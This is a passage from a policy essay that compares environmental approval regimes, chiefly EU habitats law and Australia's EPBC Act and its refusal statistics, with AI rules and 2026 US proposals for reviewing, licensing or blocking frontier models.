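The city must first show that there is no alternative, such as higher banks upstream. It then needs "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. Protecting thousands of homes would be a strong candidate. Finally, the country must compensate for the damage, perhaps by creating new mudflats nearby, so that the network of sites stays intact. It must also inform the European Commission.

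The rules are stricter if the site contains a "priority" habitat or species. Only human health, public safety or major environmental benefits then count as reasons, unless the Commission has first given an opinion on some other reason.

This exception seems better designed than a general power to weigh harms against benefits. An authority that uses it can't treat the project as harmless and must address the alternatives before the benefits. In *Methow Valley*, by contrast, the Forest Service could have gone straight to the benefits of skiing.

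Approval doesn't end the country's responsibility either. The court recognised that a project may prove harmful after approval, even if the authority made no mistake. Article 6(2) then requires the country to take appropriate steps to prevent the site from deteriorating.

#### Could AI law reverse the burden too?

A rule that requires refusal in cases of doubt is attractive for AI, because an authority will rarely be able to prove in advance that a model is dangerous. But if the rule covered all possible harm, it would block almost every deployment, since no developer could show beyond reasonable doubt that a frontier model would never help someone commit a serious crime.

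The habitats test avoids this problem by being narrow. It applies to listed sites with particular conservation objectives, and most factories and housing estates are not built near one. An AI law could confine the test to a few named harms, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. The developer would then have to remove reasonable doubt only about those harms. Even this could be demanding, because a low score on a capability test proves little.

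### Australia's early refusal

Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation (EPBC) Act 1999 protects nine "matters of national environmental significance", including World Heritage sites, threatened species and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. A company whose project may significantly affect one of them must refer it to the national government. The public has ten days to comment, according to Environmental Justice Australia's *How does the EPBC Act work?* (2024), and the environment minister, or an official acting for the minister, has 20 business days from the referral to decide.

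The National EPA, the federal environmental agency that opened in July 2026, lists five possible decisions:

| Decision | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not a controlled action | A significant impact is unlikely | The company can proceed as it described |
| Not a controlled action if done in a particular manner | A significant impact is unlikely if the company works in a specified way | The company can proceed in that way, and may face a fine if it doesn't |
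| Controlled action | A significant impact is likely | The project needs an assessment and then approval |
| Clearly unacceptable | The harm to a protected matter is clearly too great | The project stops without a full assessment |
| Part of a larger action | The company appears to have referred only a piece of its project | The minister can refuse to accept the referral |

The first three are familiar screening decisions. A "clearly unacceptable" decision also refuses the project. The law firm Ashurst explains that the purpose of this decision is to reject plainly unacceptable projects without a full assessment. This can save a company the cost of studying a project that has no chance of approval. The company can still submit a revised proposal or ask the minister to reconsider, as another law firm, Allens, notes in *Federal environmental reform*.

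The minister can consider only the referral documents and some public comments, so an early refusal suits extreme cases. An AI authority could use a similar power when a system's stated purpose is enough to justify refusing it. This power would be less suitable for a frontier model that doesn't exist yet.

If screening finds that a project needs no approval, the government can't prosecute the company under the act for doing the work, even if the work has a significant impact. Companies understandably want this certainty, but it makes the public bear the risk of a mistaken screening decision. Since August 2026, new decisions of this kind lapse after five years if the company has not substantially started work, though the minister can extend them to ten, according to Allens. Neither rule would suit software well, because a screening decision shouldn't protect a later version that nobody screened.

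#### Split referrals

Suppose a mining company refers only an access road through a forest and plans to refer the mine later. The road alone might seem harmless, and once it is built, the mine becomes harder to refuse. Under section 74A of the EPBC Act, the minister can reject the road referral and ask the company to refer the whole project.

This power is more flexible than Ireland's rule on project splitting in forestry, because it doesn't depend on a number of years or on the pieces being adjacent. But officials don't have to use it, so it works only if they notice the larger plan and are willing to act. A similar rule for AI could cover a developer that applies separately for a model, for the software that lets it act on the internet, and for its use in a bank. To apply the rule, an authority would need to know the developer's plans.

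#### What changed in late 2025

For 25 years, Australia's EPBC Act didn't define what made an impact unacceptable. On 28 November 2025, Parliament passed a large reform that defines the term for each protected matter, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act reforms* explains. For a threatened species, an unacceptable impact is a significant one that seriously impairs the species' viability. The damage must be severe compared with a baseline of what would happen without the project.

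The wording is stricter for World Heritage sites. Mondaq's *Australia's Environment Protection Reform Act 2025* quotes a definition that covers significant impacts that cause loss, damage or alteration to even part of a site's World Heritage values.

The reform also requires the minister to refuse some projects that the minister could previously choose to approve. At the final approval stage, the minister must not approve a project unless satisfied that, with any conditions taken into account, it will not have unacceptable impacts. The approval must also be consistent with new national standards. If significant harm would remain after the company has done what it can to avoid and repair it, the company must either compensate for it and produce a net gain for whatever it has damaged, or pay a charge towards restoration.

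Business groups were concerned about the test, and a late amendment removed the word "likely" from it. Allens concludes that a minister can now find an impact unacceptable only if the project *will* have that impact. Suppose experts think there is a 60% chance that a quarry will wipe out a threatened frog. Under EU habitats law, if the frog were one of the reasons for protecting the site, the authority would have to refuse the quarry or use the exception. An Australian minister might be unable to reject it at the referral stage, because the impact isn't certain.

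The final stage may be stricter. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the minister must be satisfied that an unacceptable impact will not happen. It is hard to see how a minister could be satisfied of that with a 60% chance of losing the frog. The two stages would then treat uncertainty in opposite ways. This makes some sense, because both a quick refusal and a final approval should need strong evidence, but Australian courts may have to settle how much doubt the minister can accept.

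The reform also has a large exception, which lets the minister approve a project that fails these tests if it is in the national interest, for instance because it is critical to defence or security. Coal, oil and gas production can't use this exception. Environmental Justice Australia's *The detail* criticises the exception and objects that approval depends on whether the minister "is satisfied" rather than on whether a project clearly meets the standards.

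A national interest exception would matter even more in an AI law. Governments want powerful models for defence and intelligence, so the exception could cover many of the systems that most need checking. The European version, which requires proof that no alternative exists, would be harder to misuse.

The new approval tests took effect by 1 December 2026 and apply only to projects that companies refer after the start date. Any evidence about how often Australia refuses projects therefore comes from decisions under the older, vaguer law.

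### How often Australia says no

The first refusal came almost three years after the act began. Someone had applied to use an electric grid to kill about 5,500 spectacled flying foxes, a kind of fruit bat, in November and December 2002. The minister refused on 21 March 2003, after that period had passed. This was the only refusal in the first 1,017 referrals, according to Macintosh's *Why the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act's referral, assessment and approval* (2004).

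The Australian National Audit Office later published a much fuller count, which covers the 19 years to 30 June 2019:

| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| All referrals | 6,253 |
| No approval needed | 4,038 |
| Clearly unacceptable | 10 |
| No decision at the referral stage | 359 |
| Controlled actions | 1,846 |
| Controlled actions approved | 1,050 |
| Controlled actions refused | 11 |
| Controlled actions with no final decision | 785 |

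(The auditors combined the two groups without a decision into a single figure of 1,144, and the split here follows from their other numbers.)

The refusal rate depends on which projects are counted. The 21 rejected projects were 0.3% of all referrals, but most referrals needed no approval, so including them makes the minister look more lenient. Of the 1,061 controlled actions that reached a final decision, the minister refused 11, or about 1%. Including the ten projects rejected as clearly unacceptable raises the rate to about 2%, which is probably the fairest figure for how often the act formally stopped a project that raised serious concerns.

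The audit's summary also gives a total of 5,088 "approved" projects, which is misleading for the same reason. The minister had decided that 4,038 of them needed no approval.

Refusals did not become more common. By 2015 there had been nine "clearly unacceptable" decisions and ten refusals after assessment, according to the environment department's replies in the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications' *Answers to questions on notice* (2015). The audit's figures suggest there was only one more of each in the next four years. The National EPA's current summary gives round totals of over 6,000 referrals and more than 1,000 controlled actions, but no number for refusals.

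### Does a low refusal rate mean a weak gate?

A 2% refusal rate could mean that ministers approve almost anything. It could also mean that companies avoid proposing projects they expect a minister to reject, or improve them before the decision.

The figures give some support to the deterrence explanation. No final decision had been made on 785 controlled actions, about 37 times the number formally rejected. Some were still under assessment, but in others the company had withdrawn or had stopped supplying information. If even a tenth of the 785 ended because the company expected a refusal, the act would have stopped nearly five times as many projects as were formally rejected.

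Ministers also attached conditions to 1,034 of the 1,050 approvals. In the act's first three years, 14% of referral decisions let a project skip the approval stage only if the company carried out the project in a specified way. These requirements may have protected a good deal of habitat, which refusal statistics would not show.

However, conditions are only good evidence if they work. The auditors found that 79% of the approvals they examined had conditions that broke the department's guidance or contained clerical or administrative errors. The department couldn't show that its conditions were appropriate, and it had no proper system for checking whether companies met those that applied before work began. Until the law changed in 2003, a company that ignored the "specified manner" committed an offence only if someone proved that it had caused a significant impact.

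Deterrence also requires a believable threat. Companies can't easily avoid an "unacceptable" impact when the law doesn't define one, and they have little reason to try when ministers reject about one project a year. The EU's habitats test should deter more effectively for a given number of refusals, because developers know in advance that unresolved doubt will block a project.

Another explanation is that most of the worst projects were never referred to the minister, who therefore couldn't refuse them. Macintosh warned that we can't tell from refusal counts whether decisions were too lenient without examining each project. But he found firm evidence that people were not referring most of the actions that did the greatest damage, either because they ignored the law or because the law exempted those actions. Environmental Justice Australia makes a similar complaint about the years since, pointing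 to exemptions for logging and long-running agricultural clearing.

On balance, the Australian record seems to show weak screening more than strong deterrence, mainly because of the poor conditions and the missing referrals. The 785 undecided projects are the biggest reason to be unsure of this.

Researchers could learn more by following those projects individually. If a company withdrew a week after officials warned of a refusal, that is evidence of deterrence, whereas a withdrawal because copper prices fell is irrelevant to the act's effect. Researchers could also compare the first version of each approved project with the final one. If a housing development shrank from 80 hectares of koala habitat to 30 after its referral, the process may have spared some habitat, unless the developer had inflated the first version to leave room for concessions.

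A blind review would test more directly whether the minister is too lenient. Independent ecologists could judge a random sample of approved projects against the legal standard without knowing what the minister decided. If they would have refused 20% of the projects, a 2% refusal rate would be hard to defend. Satellite images could show whether habitat loss had fallen or had continued on land that nobody had referred for assessment.

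The 2025 reform offers an imperfect natural experiment. Mallesons' *EPBC Act reform* predicted that referrals might surge before the stricter tests began, because projects already in the system would stay under the old rules. A surge would show that companies take the new tests seriously. It would also make the first year under the new law look better than it is, since some of the most harmful projects would have gone through early. Researchers would need several years of data to separate a lasting change from a rush to beat the deadline.

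An AI authority could make these questions much easier to answer if, from the start, it logged withdrawn applications and the reasons for them, and kept the first version of every application it later approved. Without these records, if it refused two models out of a hundred, nobody could tell whether the other 98 were safe when submitted, became safer because of the review, or were approved because the authority never refused anyone important.

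## Which AI rules and bills can stop a system

Australian ministers reject very few projects, but any company that refers one knows that they can. Most existing AI rules give nobody a comparable power before a system goes into use. They require tests, reports or notifications, so the best way to compare them is to look at what happens when the result is bad:

| Rule | Who judges the system first | What happens if the answer is bad |
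|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain practices | The company or public body itself | The use is illegal, and an authority can impose a fine later |
| EU rule on live face recognition by police | A judge or an independent authority | The police may not use it |
| EU conformity assessment | Usually the provider | The provider must fix the system or not sell it |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | The deployer | The deployer notifies an authority and can proceed |
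| Prior consultation under EU data protection law | The data protection authority | The authority gives advice and can ban the data processing |
| US memo on AI in federal agencies | The agency that uses the system | The agency must stop, unless one of its own officials grants a waiver |

### Bans, and one European permit

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. The banned uses include some kinds of social scoring, building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

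The bans in Article 5 are the closest thing in the AI Act to the laws that protect listed wetlands and species. Lawmakers decided on the refusal in advance, so no official has to weigh the benefits of a social scoring system against its harm. But nobody checks a new system against the list before it goes on sale, so companies have to judge for themselves whether their products are banned. In Australia, by contrast, an official reads a referral before finding a project "clearly unacceptable".

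The bans are also narrowly worded. One covers predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime, but only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It generally doesn't cover software that forecasts which streets need more patrols, which is much of what worried Selbst in 2018. A vendor could also add some facts about a person's conduct and argue that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on a profile.

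Article 5 contains one real consent decision, on live face recognition and similar technology. Police generally may not use AI to identify people remotely in public in real time, for example by comparing camera images with a watchlist. A country can allow exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a specific terrorist attack. The police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding.

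The judge can approve the use only if the evidence shows it is necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, the police can start before applying, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

This procedure has most of what a go/no-go stage needs, including an outside decision-maker and a default of "no". It probably works only because the question is so narrow. A judge can decide whether searching one railway station for one suspect is proportionate, but deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe for millions of customers is much harder because the decision isn't limited to a particular person and place.

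### Providers that certify themselves

Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, every high-risk system will need a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. For most uses in Annex III, from filtering CVs to marking exams, the provider does this check itself. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and can start selling without having to show the evidence to any authority first.

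Outside organisations called notified bodies check some of the rest. A provider of a biometric system must use one if it has not fully applied the official technical standards, or if those standards don't exist. AI in a product such as a medical device normally goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. If a notified body finds that a biometric system doesn't comply, it refuses the certificate and gives its reasons, and the provider can appeal.

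The AI Act includes a power to refuse systems in advance, but only for a minority of high-risk uses. The delay in writing technical standards might enlarge that minority slightly, because biometric companies will have to go to a notified body if the relevant standards are still missing in December 2027.

Authorities have stronger powers after a system is on the market. They can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement if it still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. This is a better substantive test than most environmental assessment laws contain, but it applies only after somebody has noticed the problem.

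The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This would work for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, but there is no practical way to get back copies that people have downloaded.

### A notification and a consultation

A bank that completes a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 must notify the national authority of the results, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. If the assessment finds that a credit-scoring model often rejects disabled applicants by mistake, discrimination law might stop the bank from using it, but Article 27 doesn't. The assessment produces a filled-in template, and the European Law Institute's model rules similarly produce a report rather than a licence.

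The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to assess any planned use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the risk would still be high with the planned safeguards in place, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before starting.

The authority has up to eight weeks to respond, can add six more for a complex case, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would break the regulation, it gives written advice. It can also use its general powers, which include a temporary or permanent ban on processing the data. The organisation doesn't need approval, so it can go ahead if the deadline passes without a response. Silence doesn't count as approval, however, and the authority can still intervene later.

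The trigger for consultation is weak because the organisation itself judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An organisation that is optimistic about its safeguards never has to consult anybody. Environmental screening has the same problem when a company promises to limit a project's harm, for example by relocating newts.

Article 36 of the GDPR lets EU countries require organisations to obtain prior authorisation, not just consult the regulator, when they process personal data for a task in the public interest, including social protection and public health. A country could therefore require a permit for a welfare-fraud model like Amsterdam's without waiting for new EU legislation.

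In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used its power under the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about a month later, after making changes. But ChatGPT had already been public for four months when the order came. The GDPR also protects only personal data, so the authority could not ban a model that helped someone design a pathogen without using anyone's data.

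### The American rule for federal agencies

The US rule that looks most like a go/no-go stage is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies only to the government's own use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a federal benefit.

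Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk in writing. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal.

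The memo gave agencies a year to comply. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that still fell short, which is a firmer consequence than anything in NEPA.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement on the ground that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small pilots can also skip the requirements under certain conditions. The waiver seems more worrying, because the official who grants it works for the agency that wants the system. The memo requires the agency to report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least count them.

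The standard is also mostly procedural. An agency can often claim to have complied if it tested a system, found serious problems and signed the form accepting them. The memo binds only agencies, so a vendor that one agency rejects can still sell the same product to a hospital chain.

### The case for a licence

Malgieri and Pasquale argue for a much stronger rule in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). High-risk AI would be unlawful by default, and a provider could deploy a system only after justifying it to a licensing agency. Their argument has several separate premises, and people can accept some and reject others.

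The proposal for a go/no-go stage starts from the premise that high-risk AI has already harmed vulnerable people in foreseeable ways. A check before deployment can catch only harm that someone could have predicted. Bias in hiring software is predictable in this sense, because anyone who tested the software on enough applications could find the bias before any employer bought it.

The next premise is that penalties come too late. Malgieri and Pasquale point out that injured people have had little recourse, and sometimes none. When a program rejects a CV, the applicant usually never finds out why, so nobody complains.

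A fine may not deter a violation that regulators are unlikely to notice. Suppose a company earns €3 million from a program that illegally marks down older applicants. If there is a 10% chance that a regulator will notice and impose a €15 million fine, the expected penalty is €1.5 million, and the program is still worth selling. A fine above €30 million would make the expected penalty larger than the earnings, but it wouldn't help the applicants who had already missed out on jobs. Raising the fine also fails for a catastrophe, because no company can pay a fine as large as the damage.

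Malgieri and Pasquale would put the burden of proof on the provider, because it built the system, chose the data and can run any test it likes, while an applicant sees only the rejection. The provider would have to show that its system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purposes are legitimate. If the evidence were inconclusive, the provider would lose, as the cockle fishers should have lost under the EU's habitats rule.

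The article sets five conditions for a licence: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. A CV-ranking program would have to protect applicants' data from theft, treat groups fairly and predict something related to doing the job. It would also have to use information suitable for the purpose, which might rule out an applicant's holiday photos. Correctability would mean that an applicant wrongly marked as lacking a degree could get the mistake fixed.

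Malgieri and Pasquale see the AI Act as a first attempt at this kind of regime, but want it to cover more systems, impose stricter requirements and make the justifications more open. The Act falls further short than these proposals suggest, because a provider that assesses its own conformity must produce a justification but also decides whether that justification is good enough.

#### What opponents say

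Licensing delays good systems along with bad ones. If a program that reads hospital scans would prevent 200 deaths a year, a six-month review would lead to about 100 deaths, and nobody would ever know which patients the program would have saved. Officials get blamed much more often for approving something dangerous than for approving something useful too slowly, so they have a reason to be overcautious.

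Supporters can reply that a licensing law should cover only high-risk uses, set deadlines and allow limited trials during the review. They can add that a bad scan-reading program would also kill people, and a hospital might not notice for months. These points answer much of the objection for systems whose benefits are uncertain. They are weaker where the existing human process is known to be bad, and there the authority should count the harm from delay as part of the no-action alternative.

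The provider would also have to prove some things that nobody can prove. As Amsterdam found, which group a model seems to treat unfairly can depend on the measure of fairness. A provider told to show that its system is "not discriminatory" could therefore fail under any design, or pass by choosing a favorable measure. The test becomes workable if the authority sets the measure and an acceptable score in advance, but then the authority, rather than the provider, has to make the hardest political decision.

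Opponents also worry that licences protect large companies. A €1 million review would take half the cash of a start-up with €2 million in the bank and could put it out of business, while a company with billions in revenue could easily pay for it. Some leading AI developers have themselves called for licensing, which strengthens this worry. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by basing fees on company size and publishing the tests, so that small firms know what to prepare for.

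The authority also needs enough competent staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed pre-release check by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. That sounds achievable with roughly five frontier labs, but licensing every CV filter in Europe would be much harder.

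Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licence would be a "prior restraint", which they accept only under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. Malgieri and Pasquale would instead put that burden on the licence applicant.

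It is far from clear that a court would treat an AI model like a film. Software that flies an aircraft needs approval, and few people consider that censorship. The censorship objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model for anyone to download, and much weaker when a bank wants to use one to score loans.

### How Washington began approving models without a licensing law

In the second half of 2026, the US government ran something close to a licensing system, though Congress had never passed one. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new frontier models for a government review of up to 30 days. The order did not give the government power to block a release.

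The voluntary system was restricting releases within weeks. The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

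A frontier developer may obey a request it can legally refuse, because it may want government contracts and has reason to fear a harsher law if something goes wrong after it has ignored a warning. Late that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions about the review, including whether it was "truly voluntary", how it would work and what counted as a frontier model.

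The administration finalised a framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework reportedly exempts some open models, which anyone can download. That exemption is hard to defend unless the exempt models are well behind the frontier. Nobody can reverse the release of an open model, so if anything it needs review more than other releases do.

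*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right demanded publication of the secret rules. Large companies had seen them, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The common worry that licences favour incumbents applies especially clearly here, because a small firm can't prepare for a test it isn't allowed to read.

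*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In October, it was still unclear which models the system covered, who had access to the framework, and whether a company could share a model with foreign governments.

The US government can in effect refuse access to an AI system, but it has adopted almost none of the procedures that accompany such a power in environmental law. European environmental authorities have to explain their refusals and screening decisions, while OpenAI's customers could not look up the criteria they had to meet for access to GPT-5.6. A company that failed to get access had no obvious decision to challenge in court, because officially the government had only made a request.

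The informal system's one advantage is speed. It went from an executive order to restrictions in the same month, while the EU's high-risk rules will take effect more than three years after the AI Act became law. But a government that can restrict a model by request can also stop making requests, or make them only to companies it dislikes.

#### The September accord

On September 29 the administration added a set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, including monitoring of what models can do. Earlier that month Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

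In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The argument for the accord is that companies can change their own controls much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

The accord now has some dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the White House's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

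An audit assesses a model but does not grant or refuse consent to release it. If an auditor concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company's promise to listen would be "morally binding", but a court could not enforce it.

#### Pauses that companies choose

Some developers have also paused training or release on their own initiative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

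Anthropic's three measures cover training, internal use and release, which is more than any current law covers. But the company both sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. Amodei can extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026), but he can also declare himself satisfied and end it.

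A company that accepts limits on itself may not want the government to have the power to impose them. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it was at the time.

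### The bills before Congress

Legislation has moved slowly. Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues, and a Senate proposal for 45 days of government access to models has made no progress. Florida has instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida won, a judge would decide whether a company could build a model, with no statute to set the test.

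A bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

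*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed options available by early December: the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3; a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

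| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Evaluation of an advanced model |
| Evaluator | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Standard | The model needs approval | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
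| Power to block | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | The government can block a dangerous model |

#### A licence or a veto

The most important difference is what happens if the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, a model without approval stays unreleased. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. SAFE and FRONTIER look more like a veto, because the government has to find that a model is dangerous and then act on that finding to stop it.

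The choice between a veto and a licence determines who bears the consequences when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can properly review ten models a year and companies produce fifteen. If it has only a veto, five models reach the public with little or no review. A licence requirement would hold those five back, and their developers would lobby their senators. Holding them back is safer at first, but pressure to clear the queue could turn approval into a formality. Malgieri and Pasquale's argument supports the licence, since a veto leaves the burden of proof on the government.

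#### When the check happens

MONITOR's approval applies to release, so a company could presumably keep using an unapproved model internally. SAFE would have government staff test models before internal deployment too. Testing at that stage matters because the research model involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face was one OpenAI used only internally.

SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs companies use to develop frontier models, and require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is the closest any of the bills comes to a decision not to build something. Environmental law has no real equivalent, because a planning authority can refuse a power station but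 doesn't limit how quickly the industry improves its turbines.

The trigger also has to define which developers it covers. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, varied its duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is easy to check, and using it spares small firms. But it has the same flaw as Ireland's hectare thresholds, because a small company with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model.

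#### The standard

FRONTIER has no binding federal standards for what counts as failing a test, so its power to block a model would depend heavily on officials' judgement of what is "dangerous". A company could not easily tell in advance whether its model would pass, and the government might struggle to defend a refusal in court.

SAFE does better because the government would set standards that models have to meet. Its other test, whether a release seems unacceptably dangerous, resembles Australia's test for "unacceptable" impacts, a term left undefined for 25 years. Congress could avoid the same problem by naming the harms that count and stating how much doubt is enough to refuse a release.

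The sponsors set a high bar for the quickest remedy, the emergency power. Representative Sara Jacobs describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That bar is reasonable for an order to switch off a system people already use. It would be too lenient as a test for new releases, because a model that could help attackers in six months might not look like an immediate danger.

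SAFE backs its standards with civil penalties and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. This liability gives developers a reason to be careful even when an evaluator misses something, but it applies only after the damage is done.

#### Deadlines and appeals

SAFE's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in that time, so any compute threshold in the law would be out of date before anyone used it.

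Some delay may be justified, because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. But Congress could require companies to submit models for testing immediately and add the binding standards later. The administration's informal reviews show that some testing can start within weeks.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover how long a review may take or who can appeal. Both could matter as much as the power to block. Under a licensing law with no time limit, the government can block a model by never deciding. But if silence counts as approval, a company can get its model approved by submitting 40,000 pages in the last week, too late for the authority to review them. Pausing the deadline while the authority waits for information, as under the GDPR, would deal with incomplete applications. If the authority still missed the deadline, the case could go to a court instead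 of being approved automatically.

The sponsors of SAFE promise "due process", which should at least let a developer contest a refusal. Environmental law also lets a project's neighbours contest an approval. An AI bill that gave appeal rights only to developers would put legal pressure on the regulator only to approve. Congress would need to decide who else could sue, because a model on the internet has no obvious equivalent of neighbours.

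None of the three is close to becoming law. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and its one Republican sponsor is Representative Celeste Maloy. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

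## Where harms that are not physical break the comparison

The three bills before Congress would all let officials block a dangerous model. For physical dangers, those officials could borrow a good deal from environmental law. If a company wants to run driverless taxis in a new city, officials can look up how often the cars have crashed elsewhere, compare that rate with human drivers' on similar streets, and estimate how many people the taxis would injure. A program that sets the wrong dose on an insulin pump also harms identifiable patients in a way that doctors can trace. An attack on a power grid is harder to predict because it depends on the attacker's decisions, but officials can still measure where a blackout occurs, how long it lasts and how many homes lose heating.

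Data centres fit the model even better, since a planning authority can assess one like any other large building that uses land, water and electricity. But outside individual case studies, researchers struggle to attribute environmental damage to AI or to a particular company, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's systemic environmental risks.

Most proposals for AI assessment began with harms that aren't physical: discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation, wrongful accusation and damage to public debate. These can be worse than living next to a noisy factory. But environmental impact assessment relies on five things that are usually available for a factory and often missing for these harms: a baseline, a boundary in space, a traceable cause, agreement that the effect is bad, and a unit of measurement.

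Environmental law ran into the same problem in the early 1980s, at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

### Fear of a second accident

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and small children, and many residents left home for several days. The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered its owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep it shut down until the NRC decided whether it was safe to run.

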